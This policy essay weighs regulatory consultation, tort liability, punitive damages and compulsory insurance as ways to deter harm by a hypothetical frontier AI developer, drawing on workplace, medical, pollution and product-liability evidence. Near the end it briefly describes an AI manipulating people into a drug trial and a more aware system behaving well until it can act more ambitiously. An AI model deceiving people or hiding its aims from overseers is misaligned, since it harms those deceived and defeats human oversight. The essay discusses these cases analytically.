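Part of the problem is that only 101 of the nearly 18,000 businesses in the latest comparison had a consultation, and only 42 of the 101 were outside fixed-site industries. A few serious accidents can change the average for so small a group. Foley's long-run average for businesses outside fixed sites is also unstable. Their claims fell by an average of 5.2 per cent after consultations from 1999 to 2008, but rose by 6.1 per cent in the later period, largely because of two bad years. The consultations also vary, from a review of a whole safety programme to a question about one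 hazard, and some don't involve a site visit.

The effect of consultations may also depend on the type of injury. Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause muscle and joint disorders. When Foley leaves those injuries out, the five-year fall after consultations at fixed sites shrinks from 21.3 to 10.7 per cent, while the fall after inspections hardly changes. This may be because consultants help with problems that inspectors pay less attention to when they have no specific rule to enforce. That would matter for frontier AI, where many risks also lack a detailed rule, but there were too few consultations to put much weight on the difference.

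### Who asks for advice?

Even a large and consistent fall in claims after consultations wouldn't prove that the advice worked, because employers choose whether to ask for it (self-selection). A manager who requests a safety consultation may already care more about safety than other managers, or may have just received money for new equipment, so claims might have fallen without the visit.

Consultation can also look effective because of when firms ask for it. Suppose a factory usually has four injury claims a year. One year it happens to have eight, and the alarmed manager asks for a consultation. The next year it has four again. Claims have halved since the consultation, even if the advice changed nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

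Something like this happened in Ohio, where the state's workers' compensation insurer offers free safety advice, usually at the employer's request. Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, in *The Impact of a State-Based Workers’ Compensation Insurer’s Risk Control Services*, found that claims tended to rise in the quarter of an employer's first visit and the quarter before. Simply comparing those quarters with the following year would have made the advice look more effective than it was.

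To deal with this, the researchers left out those six months and compared the two years before them with the two years after the first visit. They matched each advised employer with an unadvised one of similar size and claims history in the same industry. They also tried to match employers that had just had an expensive claim with others that had too. This produced 4,178 pairs.

With these adjustments, the total claims rate rose slightly among advised employers compared with their matches. The rate of claims involving eight or more days off work stayed similar or fell, and the cost of claims fell. Wurzelbacher and colleagues conclude that the programme reduced costs, with further gains up to the fourth visit. But matching can't account for a manager's motivation, and the adviser was an insurer that could not inspect for breaches or impose fines.

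Washington's figures have a similar weakness. Foley excludes businesses that had a visit in the previous two years and adjusts for earlier claims, but he can't observe why an employer asked for help. The inspected businesses aren't a random group either, since about two thirds of those in the latest comparison were inspected because of events such as a worker's complaint, a referral or a serious injury. The similar results for inspections and consultations at fixed sites therefore come from comparing employers that officials had a reason to visit with employers that invited them.

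Random assignment avoids the problem because the employer's motivation no longer decides who gets advice. This probably helps explain why the two randomised trials gave less encouraging results than Washington's annual comparisons, although the trials also tested different kinds of advice in different industries.

A regulator of frontier developers would face the same difficulty. If Larch volunteered its model for government testing and later had fewer incidents than a developer that refused, the testing might have helped, or Larch might have been more careful from the start.

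### Combining advice with inspection

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) covered 37 publications from Europe and North America and combined suitable studies with those from an earlier review. Its main comparison, between inspected and uninspected workplaces, doesn't isolate the effect of advice. One included study examined "supportive" inspections, in which inspection and advice probably overlap.

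Across 12 studies, inspected workplaces had a 25 per cent lower risk of injury than uninspected ones (95 per cent confidence interval, 3 to 43 per cent lower). Across five studies, their risk of non-compliance was 32 per cent lower, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (95 per cent confidence interval, 55 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher).

The studies' results varied so much that these averages are a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was above 99 per cent for both injuries and compliance. The studies ranged from US coal mines in the 1970s to Italian factories in the 2000s, and used different definitions of injuries and inspections. Nearly all were observational, and Schubert and colleagues didn't assess the risk of bias in the newer ones. Taken alone, the two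 newer studies of injuries showed a smaller reduction of 11 per cent.

Some of the studies in the review looked at advice given alongside inspections. Schubert and colleagues cite a US study suggesting that combining inspections with consultation visits might reduce deaths more than inspections alone. Two other studies found that employers were more likely to introduce safety measures when an extra consultation session for managers followed the inspection.

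This comparison is more useful to a regulator that already has the power to inspect. It suggests that advice can help an employer act on what an inspector has found. In Larch's case, officials might establish that the filter fails, then explain which kinds of screening have worked for other developers. The evidence is thin, and it doesn't show that the consultation would have worked without the inspection.

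The review also found that inspections were more effective when they ended in an order. In Foley's five-year averages, claims at fixed sites fell by 24.7 per cent after inspections with a citation and by 15.5 per cent after those without. The cited workplaces probably had more to fix, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

### When the adviser also decides

Companies have a stronger reason to listen when the adviser will later judge their product. The European Medicines Agency advises drug companies on how to design clinical trials and later assesses whether the results justify approving the drug in the EU. The advice isn't binding, but a company that ignores it risks spending years on a trial that the agency won't find convincing.

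Regnstrom and colleagues (2010) and Hofer and colleagues (2015) both found that companies that followed this advice were more likely to have their drugs approved than those that didn't. The companies chose for themselves whether to follow it.

A large company can usually afford the bigger or longer trial that the agency recommends, and it may also be better at choosing promising drugs and preparing applications. To use invented figures, suppose 85 per cent of large companies and 50 per cent of small ones win approval, whether or not they follow the advice. If 80 of 100 large companies follow it but only 30 of 100 small ones do, about 75 per cent of the companies that follow the advice win approval, compared with about 58 per cent of the rest. The advice appears to improve the chance of approval even though it has no effect.

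Approval is also an awkward measure of success. The agency advises companies on what evidence it wants and then judges whether they have provided it, so a higher approval rate partly shows that companies gave the agency what it had asked for. That is a form of compliance, and it can spare patients from badly designed trials, but it doesn't show that the advice made the approved drugs safer.

The agency that advises drug companies can also refuse to approve their drugs. If officials could only advise Larch, it might not respond as drug companies do.

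### Cooperative and coercive enforcement

Research on pollution has a similar limit. Dietrich Earnhart, an economist, and Robert Glicksman, a law professor, have studied how US chemical plants respond to cooperative and coercive enforcement of water pollution rules. Officials taking a cooperative approach help a plant solve its problems, while those taking a coercive approach rely more on penalties. Both approaches enforce binding limits, and a plant on friendly terms with its regulator can still be fined, so the research compares two ways of enforcing a rule.

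These studies can't show whether advice improves compliance more than the threat of a lawsuit does, because the firms they compare generally faced the same liability law. The trials in Norway and Ontario compare advice or inspection with no additional contact, Washington's reports compare visited with unvisited businesses, and the drug studies compare companies that followed advice with companies that didn't. A direct test would require some firms to receive advice while similar firms faced a greater risk of being sued.

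## Does the threat of being sued make firms and professionals safer?

Legislators have often changed how much an injured person can win in court, so researchers can compare injuries before and after. The results are mixed. Most studies of doctors find no link between the threat of a lawsuit and the quality of care. However, one study found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose by 10 to 15 per cent after five states limited damages. Accidents in small aircraft became less likely after Congress ended manufacturers' liability for old planes. All these studies compare more liability with less, so they don't show whether the threat of a lawsuit improves safety more than advice from a regulator does.

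### What most malpractice studies find

Medical malpractice law is mostly negligence law applied to health care, with professional standards as the test of reasonable care. Economists have studied it more than any other kind of liability for injuries, partly because every US state has changed its malpractice rules.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. Some measured the threat of a lawsuit by malpractice insurance prices or the number of paid claims, and others by changes in state law. Many studies appear in more than one row of this table.

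| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, including injuries to babies | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside maternity care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

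Counting studies this way can hide a real effect. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review, points out that 21 of the 37 studies measured the threat by the number or cost of claims or the price of insurance. A hospital that makes more mistakes will usually attract more claims. If those claims then make it more careful, the two effects can cancel out, and a researcher will find no association. Sage and Underhill also suspect that the review understates the effect of liability because it includes small changes in the law that doctors may never have noticed.

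### States that capped damages

Studying changes in state law avoids some of this problem because one hospital's mistakes don't change the law. The most studied change is a cap on non-economic damages, the part of an award that pays for pain and suffering rather than medical bills or lost wages. Caps seem to reduce the threat of being sued. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) counts 13 results from before-and-after studies of caps or of malpractice reform in general. Ten showed a fall in claims, insurance premiums or doctors' sense of risk, and three showed no effect.

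Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, asked whether caps on damages made hospitals less safe. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that adopted none.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. In an invented example, preventable injuries rise from 20 to 21 per 1,000 patients in states with a cap and fall from 20 to 19 elsewhere. Without the cap, the rate would presumably have fallen to 19 there too. The estimated effect of the cap is therefore two extra injuries per 1,000 patients, although the rate in the capped states rose by only one.

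The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early version of the study for the online law journal Jotwell. She reports that a broad range of preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent after the caps, with no noticeable rise in deaths. Zabinski's employer, in its summary of the published version, refers more cautiously to an increase in "certain" non-fatal events.

The injury figures come from hospital billing records, which miss some mistakes. The results were similar across types of injury and across states, which makes a coincidence less likely. But Black and Zabinski's 2015 working paper reports that safety declined gradually. That is plausible if good habits take years to erode, but it also leaves more time for other changes in health care or regulation in those states, which Zabinski and Black acknowledge could be responsible.

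Other studies of caps have reached different results. Courtemanche and Garuccio list several that found no change in deaths, one that found more deaths from medical or surgical complications, and two that found fewer accidental deaths. They conclude that caps generally don't harm patients. A hospital association paid for their review, and hospitals benefit from lower liability. They acknowledge that a study may find no effect because its data are too noisy to show one.

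Reviews can disagree about even the direction of a study's result. Currie and MacLeod's study of births reported more complications after caps on damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe it that way, but van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, describe it as showing fewer.

### Patients who could not sue

A cap on damages leaves most of the threat of a lawsuit in place. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied a setting where that threat was entirely absent for one group of patients. At the time, active-duty members of the US military could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital. Their relatives could sue over care at the same hospital, and everyone could sue over treatment at a civilian one.

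To separate the effect of liability from other differences between military and civilian hospitals, Frakes and Gruber measured the gap in care between the two for active-duty patients and subtracted the same gap for patients who could sue in either place. They also studied the closure of some military hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

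Frakes and Gruber found that spending on hospital patients was about 5 per cent lower when the patients couldn't sue, and that these patients received 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. They found no measurable increase in deaths or readmissions. The threat of a lawsuit changed what doctors did, but mostly through defensive medicine, in which they ordered more tests with no clear benefit to patients.

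Active-duty personnel are healthier than most people, so a small increase in harm would be hard to detect. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, so they have less reason to order tests for the fees.

The savings from limiting lawsuits have to be weighed against any harm. In *The Welfare Effects of Medical Malpractice Liability*, Lakdawalla and Seabury (2009) concluded that reducing malpractice costs was unlikely to be worthwhile at the values economists normally place on a life.

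### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Earlier studies often measured deaths soon after a change in the law. If the extra mistakes are mostly non-fatal and build up over years, as Zabinski and Black found, those studies would miss them.

The military study also tests less than the complete removal of liability. Military hospitals treated patients who could sue alongside patients who couldn't, so they still had a reason to maintain good infection control and train their surgeons, which would protect both groups. The comparison can detect changes in decisions doctors make for individual patients, such as ordering a scan, but it would tend to miss changes in precautions that cover a whole hospital. A state cap weakens the reason to take both kinds of precaution.

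The threat of being sued also gives doctors only a weak incentive to take care. Engstrom notes that only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims ends without payment. Insurance usually covers the rest, and premiums typically don't depend on the doctor's own record. In Shavell's example, a firm that could cause $55,000 of harm would spend only $47 on care if 2 per cent of its victims sued, instead of the ideal $86.12. Insurance that ignored the firm's record would reduce its spending on care further.

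Doctors' beliefs about the law may matter more than the law itself. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite a study in which doctors in Texas feared lawsuits much more than doctors in Denmark did, yet knew far less about their own law. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, a later paper on births, Frakes and Gruber write that it is unclear how much limited reforms such as caps change doctors' sense of risk, whereas complete immunity is easier to notice.

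Changing the standard of care may have more effect than changing the damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, studied states that changed how courts decide whether a doctor was negligent. They found signs that treatment improved when the standard was raised, but no sign that it got worse when the standard was lowered. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor. Stating clearly what doctors should do may therefore have an effect even if changing the size of awards doesn't.

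Safety also depends on which defendant pays. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one of the defendants, however small its share of the blame. Many states have limited this rule, and Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results showing better outcomes at birth after such limits, three showing no effect and none showing worse outcomes, possibly because a careless doctor can no longer rely on a richer hospital to pay. The reform probably made some defendants safer by making them pay for their own mistakes, even though it reduced what patients could collect overall.

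A frontier developer is more like a hospital than a doctor, because it has lawyers who keep track of the law and managers who can change a procedure for everyone. Sage and Underhill expect liability to work better when it falls on hospitals, because serious errors often result from how an organisation works rather than from one person's carelessness. Most of the studies Mello and colleagues reviewed tested a system centred on individual doctors, so their results may understate how much liability could affect Larch.

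### Drivers and company directors

Some governments have replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, which pays victims regardless of who caused the crash. If fear of being sued made people drive carefully, accidents should have increased after the change. Van Rooij and Brownlee found six studies that reported between 2 and 15 per cent more fatal accidents and five that reported no effect. Drivers have other reasons to avoid a crash, including their own safety.

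The evidence that liability deters is most consistent for company directors. Shareholders can sue directors for damaging the company, and many companies insure their directors against these suits. Seven studies covered by van Rooij and Brownlee found that risky or opportunistic decisions were more common where directors had this insurance. For example, insured directors were more likely to overpay when buying another company, and their firms were more likely to have to correct published earnings.

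The evidence on directors' insurance is relevant to AI because it concerns senior managers making deliberate decisions, often with legal advice. But directors who are planning something risky have more reason to buy insurance, so the insurance may not have caused the risk-taking. The harm also falls on shareholders, who can see a loss in the share price and usually know whom to blame, while the clinics in Larch's case may not know that they were harmed or who was responsible.

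### Small aircraft and medical implants

Reviews of product liability are older and cover fewer studies. Van Rooij and Brownlee found only a 1992 survey, which covered two studies of product liability with mixed results. Two newer studies examine what happened after makers' or suppliers' liability changed sharply.

By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft were facing lawsuits over planes they had built decades before. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against them over planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used that age limit to study how liability affects accidents. If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping old planes safe, those planes should have become more dangerous when the threat ended.

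Accidents became less likely, and pilots and owners appeared to take more care. Helland and Tabarrok attribute this to less moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Once owners and pilots knew that the maker would no longer pay after a crash, they had more reason to look after the plane.

The study provides less evidence about how liability affects design, because a maker can't redesign a plane it sold 20 years ago and still faces lawsuits over new planes until they reach the age limit. Frontier AI differs here too, because Larch can improve the filter on a model it runs on its own computers. If Larch had published the model for anyone to download, it would have much less control over it, and the model would be more like an old plane.

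Lawsuits can also discourage useful products. Galasso and Luo, in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, note that legal scholars have warned of this "chilling effect". In a separate study, they examined what happened after jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, failed and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, a much larger chemical company that had supplied a material for the implants. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them was expensive, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

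Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after the lawsuits. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own innovation showed no significant change. The suppliers made little money from implants and could easily leave that market, just as some vaccine makers stopped making vaccines when lawsuits over them increased. Much of the harm fell on patients who needed better implants. But patents don't measure safety, and some of the abandoned designs might have been dangerous.

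### The dispute over product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argue that lawsuits add little to the safety of many widely sold products, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous and regulators already set safety standards. They also argue that many victims have health insurance or other ways of covering their losses, and that lawsuits are an expensive way to provide any extra safety or compensation. In a separate survey of liability, Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

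Law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, arguing that Polinsky and Shavell underestimate how much lawsuits deter and how much victims need the money. They also object to judging the law only by its costs and its effect on accidents. In their view, people wrongfully injured by a company are entitled to hold it to account, and the courts let them do so.

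The aircraft study supports Polinsky and Shavell's argument. Small planes have expert owners and a strong safety regulator, and accidents fell when liability was reduced. The implant study supports Polinsky and Shavell's concern about cost. The hospital results fit their argument less well. Hospitals have regulators, and doctors have professional and moral reasons to avoid hurting patients, but Zabinski and Black found more injuries when the threat of lawsuits weakened.

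None of these studies tests whether victims deserve the chance to sue. Goldberg and Zipursky could be right that they do even if lawsuits prevented no accidents, but that wouldn't help a government choose how to make companies safer.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is also weaker for Larch. Shavell explains that if customers fully understand a product's risks, they will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the maker the right incentive to improve it even without liability. But the clinics weren't Larch's customers, so they couldn't protect themselves by buying a safer model. Market pressure does little to protect bystanders unless customers care about them, and a new industry may not yet have an effective safety regulator.

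### Documents and settlement terms

Lawsuits can affect safety in ways that studies of damages don't measure. One way is through discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before a trial. Sage and Underhill call this the "information function" of a lawsuit, because it can reveal why somebody was injured.

Minnesota and a health insurer sued the tobacco industry in 1994. Discovery produced millions of pages of internal documents, including company research on nicotine and plans for marketing to young people. When the companies settled in 1998, they agreed to keep the documents available to the public. Researchers and regulators still use them.

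Discovery can therefore make up for a main weakness of consultation. Larch could leave an awkward test out of a voluntary conversation with officials, but in a lawsuit it would have to hand over the relevant records. But it would do so only after the harm, and only if the clinics had found enough evidence to sue. Judges can also keep documents confidential, and many settlements are secret.

A company that might have to hand over its records in a lawsuit may avoid looking for problems or writing them down. Engstrom notes that many experts believe malpractice law has this effect in hospitals, where fear of being sued leads staff to hide mistakes that others could have learned from. The same effect at Larch would also make consultation less useful, since officials can't review a test that Larch decided not to run.

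A settlement can also require a company to change its conduct. In November 1998, the largest American tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that the companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop using cartoon characters in advertising, take down most outdoor advertisements and stop putting cigarette brand names on clothing and other merchandise.

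Such terms resemble regulation, except that the companies negotiate them with plaintiffs rather than having a legislature or agency impose them. They can be much more specific than a damages award, which leaves the company to decide what to change. But it is hard to say how much the advertising terms reduced smoking, because the companies raised cigarette prices at the same time to pay for the settlement.

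## Can liability deter a harm larger than the firm can pay for?

Liability can only partly deter a harm larger than the firm can pay for. In Shavell's model, a firm has no reason to take more care to avoid the part of a harm that exceeds the value of its assets. Evidence from chemical plants and oil wells suggests that real companies behave roughly this way. Punitive damages and compulsory insurance could restore some of the missing incentive, but neither would cover the largest harms people fear from AI.

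### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

Under limited liability, a parent company can usually lose what it invested in a subsidiary but doesn't have to pay the subsidiary's other debts. For a time, federal appeals courts in some parts of the United States made an exception for toxic sites. The Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters pay to clean up contaminated land, at an average cost of $43 million per priority site. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, these courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Other courts protected the parent unless it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

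In 1998, in United States v. Bestfoods, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests for holding parent companies liable. After that, a parent that hadn't abused the corporate form would pay only if it had operated the polluting plant itself.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the decision to measure what happens when a parent has less to lose. Using data from 1994 to 2003, they compared plants in regions where the decision gave parents new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. Because they compared plants that shared a parent and plants that used the same chemicals, a company-wide policy or falling demand for one chemical is unlikely to explain the result.

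In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5 to 9 per cent relative to other plants, without noticeably raising output or employment. They made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, but kept improving routines such as record keeping as before.

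Most of the extra pollution came from the less solvent subsidiaries. That fits the theory, because a subsidiary with plenty of money still has to pay for its own clean-up, and the parent bears the cost through the value of its shares.

The plants reported their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and can punish false reports. Akey and Appel also note that the agency may have become less willing to pursue subsidiaries near bankruptcy, since it could recover less from them. Weaker enforcement could then account for some of the effect.

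Another federal law regulated waste disposal at working plants throughout the period, so the study measures the effect of weakening liability while regulation stayed in place. Regulation may have kept the increase small, but it didn't fully replace the lost threat of having to pay.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American company, handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two of its former employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River, and fumes from the small firm's plant occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected, because by then the firm was worth $32.

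*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) tells this story and examines whether such arrangements are common. Alberini and Austin studied state laws on contaminated sites that the federal programme doesn't cover. Twenty-seven states held polluters strictly liable in 1987, rising to 40 by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence. For each state and year, they counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants, about 13 on average.

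Strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries once Alberini and Austin accounted for the fact that states with bad spill records were more likely to adopt it, although general changes from year to year offset part of the difference. Without that adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states. A separate estimate suggests a smaller benefit, a reduction of about 10 per cent after five years of strict liability. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain.

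The results also differed by plant size. In strict-liability states, a 1 per cent increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24 per cent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries instead rose with the number of larger plants, by 1.73 per cent for each 1 per cent increase.

We would expect this if large companies had passed dangerous work to small ones that couldn't pay for an accident. But we can't tell from state totals whether any company did this, and a plant with 15 workers may belong to a wealthy corporation. In the version they published in 2002, Alberini and Austin wrote more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but hadn't necessarily grown in number.

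Shipowners also found ways to limit what they could lose. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in American waters. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that some shippers prepared to put each tanker into a separate company with few other assets. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991, though much of that rise may have come before the Act. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil at sea and bear the liability for a fee of at least 10 cents a barrel.

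Oil wells can move to weaker companies too. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells were especially likely to go to low-earning companies, and the new owners were less likely to plug them. Unplugged wells are a pollution risk.

Larch could try something similar by licensing its model to a small company that sells access to the public. Moving training to a small company would be harder, because few could afford the computing power. A court might still hold Larch liable for the model's design, but if the small company's own mistakes caused the harm, victims could be left with nobody able to pay.

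### Making drillers insure themselves

Texas dealt with this problem through a 2001 law that required oil and gas companies to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set the premium according to a company's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, so a careless driller with little money would pay more.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared how small and large companies responded. Small companies improved their environmental performance substantially and produced less. Much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but didn't change meaningfully among large ones. The small companies with the worst records left the industry.

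The different responses are good evidence that inability to pay was the cause. Large drillers already had enough assets to lose, so the insurance requirement changed little for them. If violations had fallen because of better technology or a change in the oil price, large drillers would probably have improved as well.

Some of the improvement came from bad companies leaving rather than from small drillers becoming more careful. That still protects the public when safer companies take over the work. It would be less welcome in frontier AI, where a rule that drove out one or two developers could leave very little competition.

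### What a frontier developer could pay

Frontier developers are much more like the large drillers. If Larch were worth $1 trillion, it could easily pay $500 million for the damage to the clinics. It could probably survive a far larger bill if it could pay over time, as the tobacco companies did after their 1998 settlement. For harms of this size, the clinics' difficulty in proving their case is a bigger obstacle to deterrence than Larch's ability to pay.

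A catastrophe, however, could cause more harm than Larch could pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI liability, uses the example of an AI system that kills one million people. If a court valued each death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the loss would be $10 trillion, or ten times Larch's value.

Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of this catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10,000, reducing expected harm by $1 billion a year. Larch can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall by only $100 million a year. If the safeguard cost $300 million a year, Larch would have no financial reason to buy it, even though the public would gain more than three times the cost.

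Victims would collect much less than $1 trillion. A company's valuation depends mostly on the profits investors expect, and those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe. Shareholders would lose most of their money even without a lawsuit, so liability would add little to their existing reason to be careful.

Some harms would never reach a court. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a disaster could be so disruptive that the legal system stopped working. The expected payment for such a disaster is zero, even if the developer is rich.

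Anthropic took a different view of liability in 2024, when it wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models. It preferred deterrence to enforcement before harm, and accepted that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough while AI safety remains an unsolved problem, and that the threat of liability can't deter a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

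### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes two changes to deal with these problems. One is strict liability, because he expects courts in negligence cases to ask only whether the developer took well-established precautions. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Similarly, a court probably wouldn't ask whether Larch should have trained such a capable model.

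The other change is to award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of an uninsurable one. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The injured patients can sue, but compensating them wouldn't cover the danger of a similar system deceiving people on a much larger scale. Weil would have the court add damages for that risk.

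The size of the award depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. If there were 1,000, adding $10 billion to each award would make developers pay $10 trillion in total, the full cost of the catastrophe that kills a million people. Larch could afford $10 billion. If there were only 10 near misses, each award would have to be $1 trillion, which would take everything Larch has. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail at that ratio. He suggests that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to require a regulator's approval before sale, as they do for medicines.

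In the most extreme case, the deaths of 8 billion people, a firm could not pay the damages even if they were spread over 1,000 near misses. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $80,000 trillion, so each near miss would require an award of $80 trillion.

The proposal also assumes that whatever prevents near misses will prevent catastrophes. But a developer might train its system to stop the visible misconduct without removing the cause. Weil himself notes that a more aware system might behave well until it could do something more ambitious. Until then, such a system would produce no lawsuits, and its developer would look safer than a competitor whose system had obvious faults.

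American courts would also struggle to make awards this large. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the clinics lost $50 million, a punitive award of nine times that would be $450 million, far short of $10 billion. Courts can take into account harm the plaintiff narrowly escaped. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside it.

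State law usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, whereas Weil wants them even when a developer has been careful. A legislature could change that requirement but not the constitutional limit.

Punitive damages for near misses are also hard to set, because the court has to put a figure on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Weil (2025) argues in *The case for AI liability* that lawsuits work even when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, because the payment depends on injuries that have happened. That advantage applies to ordinary harms but not to punitive damages for near misses. Weil wants researchers to develop methods for estimating the risk of such catastrophes, but until they do, two juries could reach figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

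### The nuclear model

Another proposal is to make developers insure against catastrophes, as the United States requires of nuclear power companies. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a reactor accident into layers.

The first layer is private insurance, which currently covers up to $500 million per site. If the damage is greater, every company with a large commercial reactor has to contribute, whichever plant had the accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5 per cent more if needed for claims and legal costs. Companies can pay it in annual instalments of about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether and how to compensate the remaining victims.

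An accident that caused $5 billion of damage, for example, would use up the $500 million policy and leave reactor owners to share the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. Owners therefore have a reason to care about safety at one another's plants, and American operators also run a peer-review system.

The Act makes victims more likely to receive some money quickly, but its cap doesn't fix the original incentive problem. Companies pay no more under the Act for an accident that causes $100 billion of damage than for one that causes $16 billion. Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people rather than prevent catastrophes. He also thinks regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but don't yet know how to make frontier AI safe, which makes it riskier to limit what developers owe.

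American nuclear plants need licences and face close inspection as well as carrying insurance, so their good safety record doesn't show that the insurance works.

A pool of frontier developers would have far fewer members. Five developers would have to contribute $3.2 billion each to raise $16 billion. A company worth $1 trillion could afford that, but the pool would cover less than 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. Even if each developer contributed $100 billion, the pool would cover only 5 per cent. A catastrophe might also reduce the value of every AI company at once, just when the pool needed their money.

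### When insurers reduce risk

Compulsory insurance can still help if insurers make developers safer, but it also creates moral hazard by shifting the cost of accidents to the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh this moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it didn't fund the article.

Larch's filter shows how both effects can arise. Under strict liability, the better filter costs $4 million and saves Larch $5 million in expected payments. If an insurer takes over those payments and charges the same premium with either filter, Larch has no reason to buy the better one. Larch buys it if the insurer lowers the premium by $5 million for the better filter. The insurer can also refuse to cover Larch without the better filter, or require Larch to pay the first part of any claim.

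Trout cites cases where insurers have audited companies, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter rules. In other cases, they have charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information that could be used against them in court.

Trout concludes that insurers can do the most to reduce harm when other pressures are weak. Those pressures are often weak for catastrophes that hurt bystanders, because the market does little to discourage them and managers tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen. Frontier developers also compete for market share, which gives them a reason to put capabilities ahead of safety. Insurers can do less to reduce harm from smaller accidents that hurt a company's own customers.

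He therefore opposes requiring developers to insure against everything. Competing insurers could satisfy that requirement with cheap policies that exclude the worst risks. He would require cover only for catastrophes and encourage the few large developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would also ban a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it wholly owns, since the risk would stay with the company.

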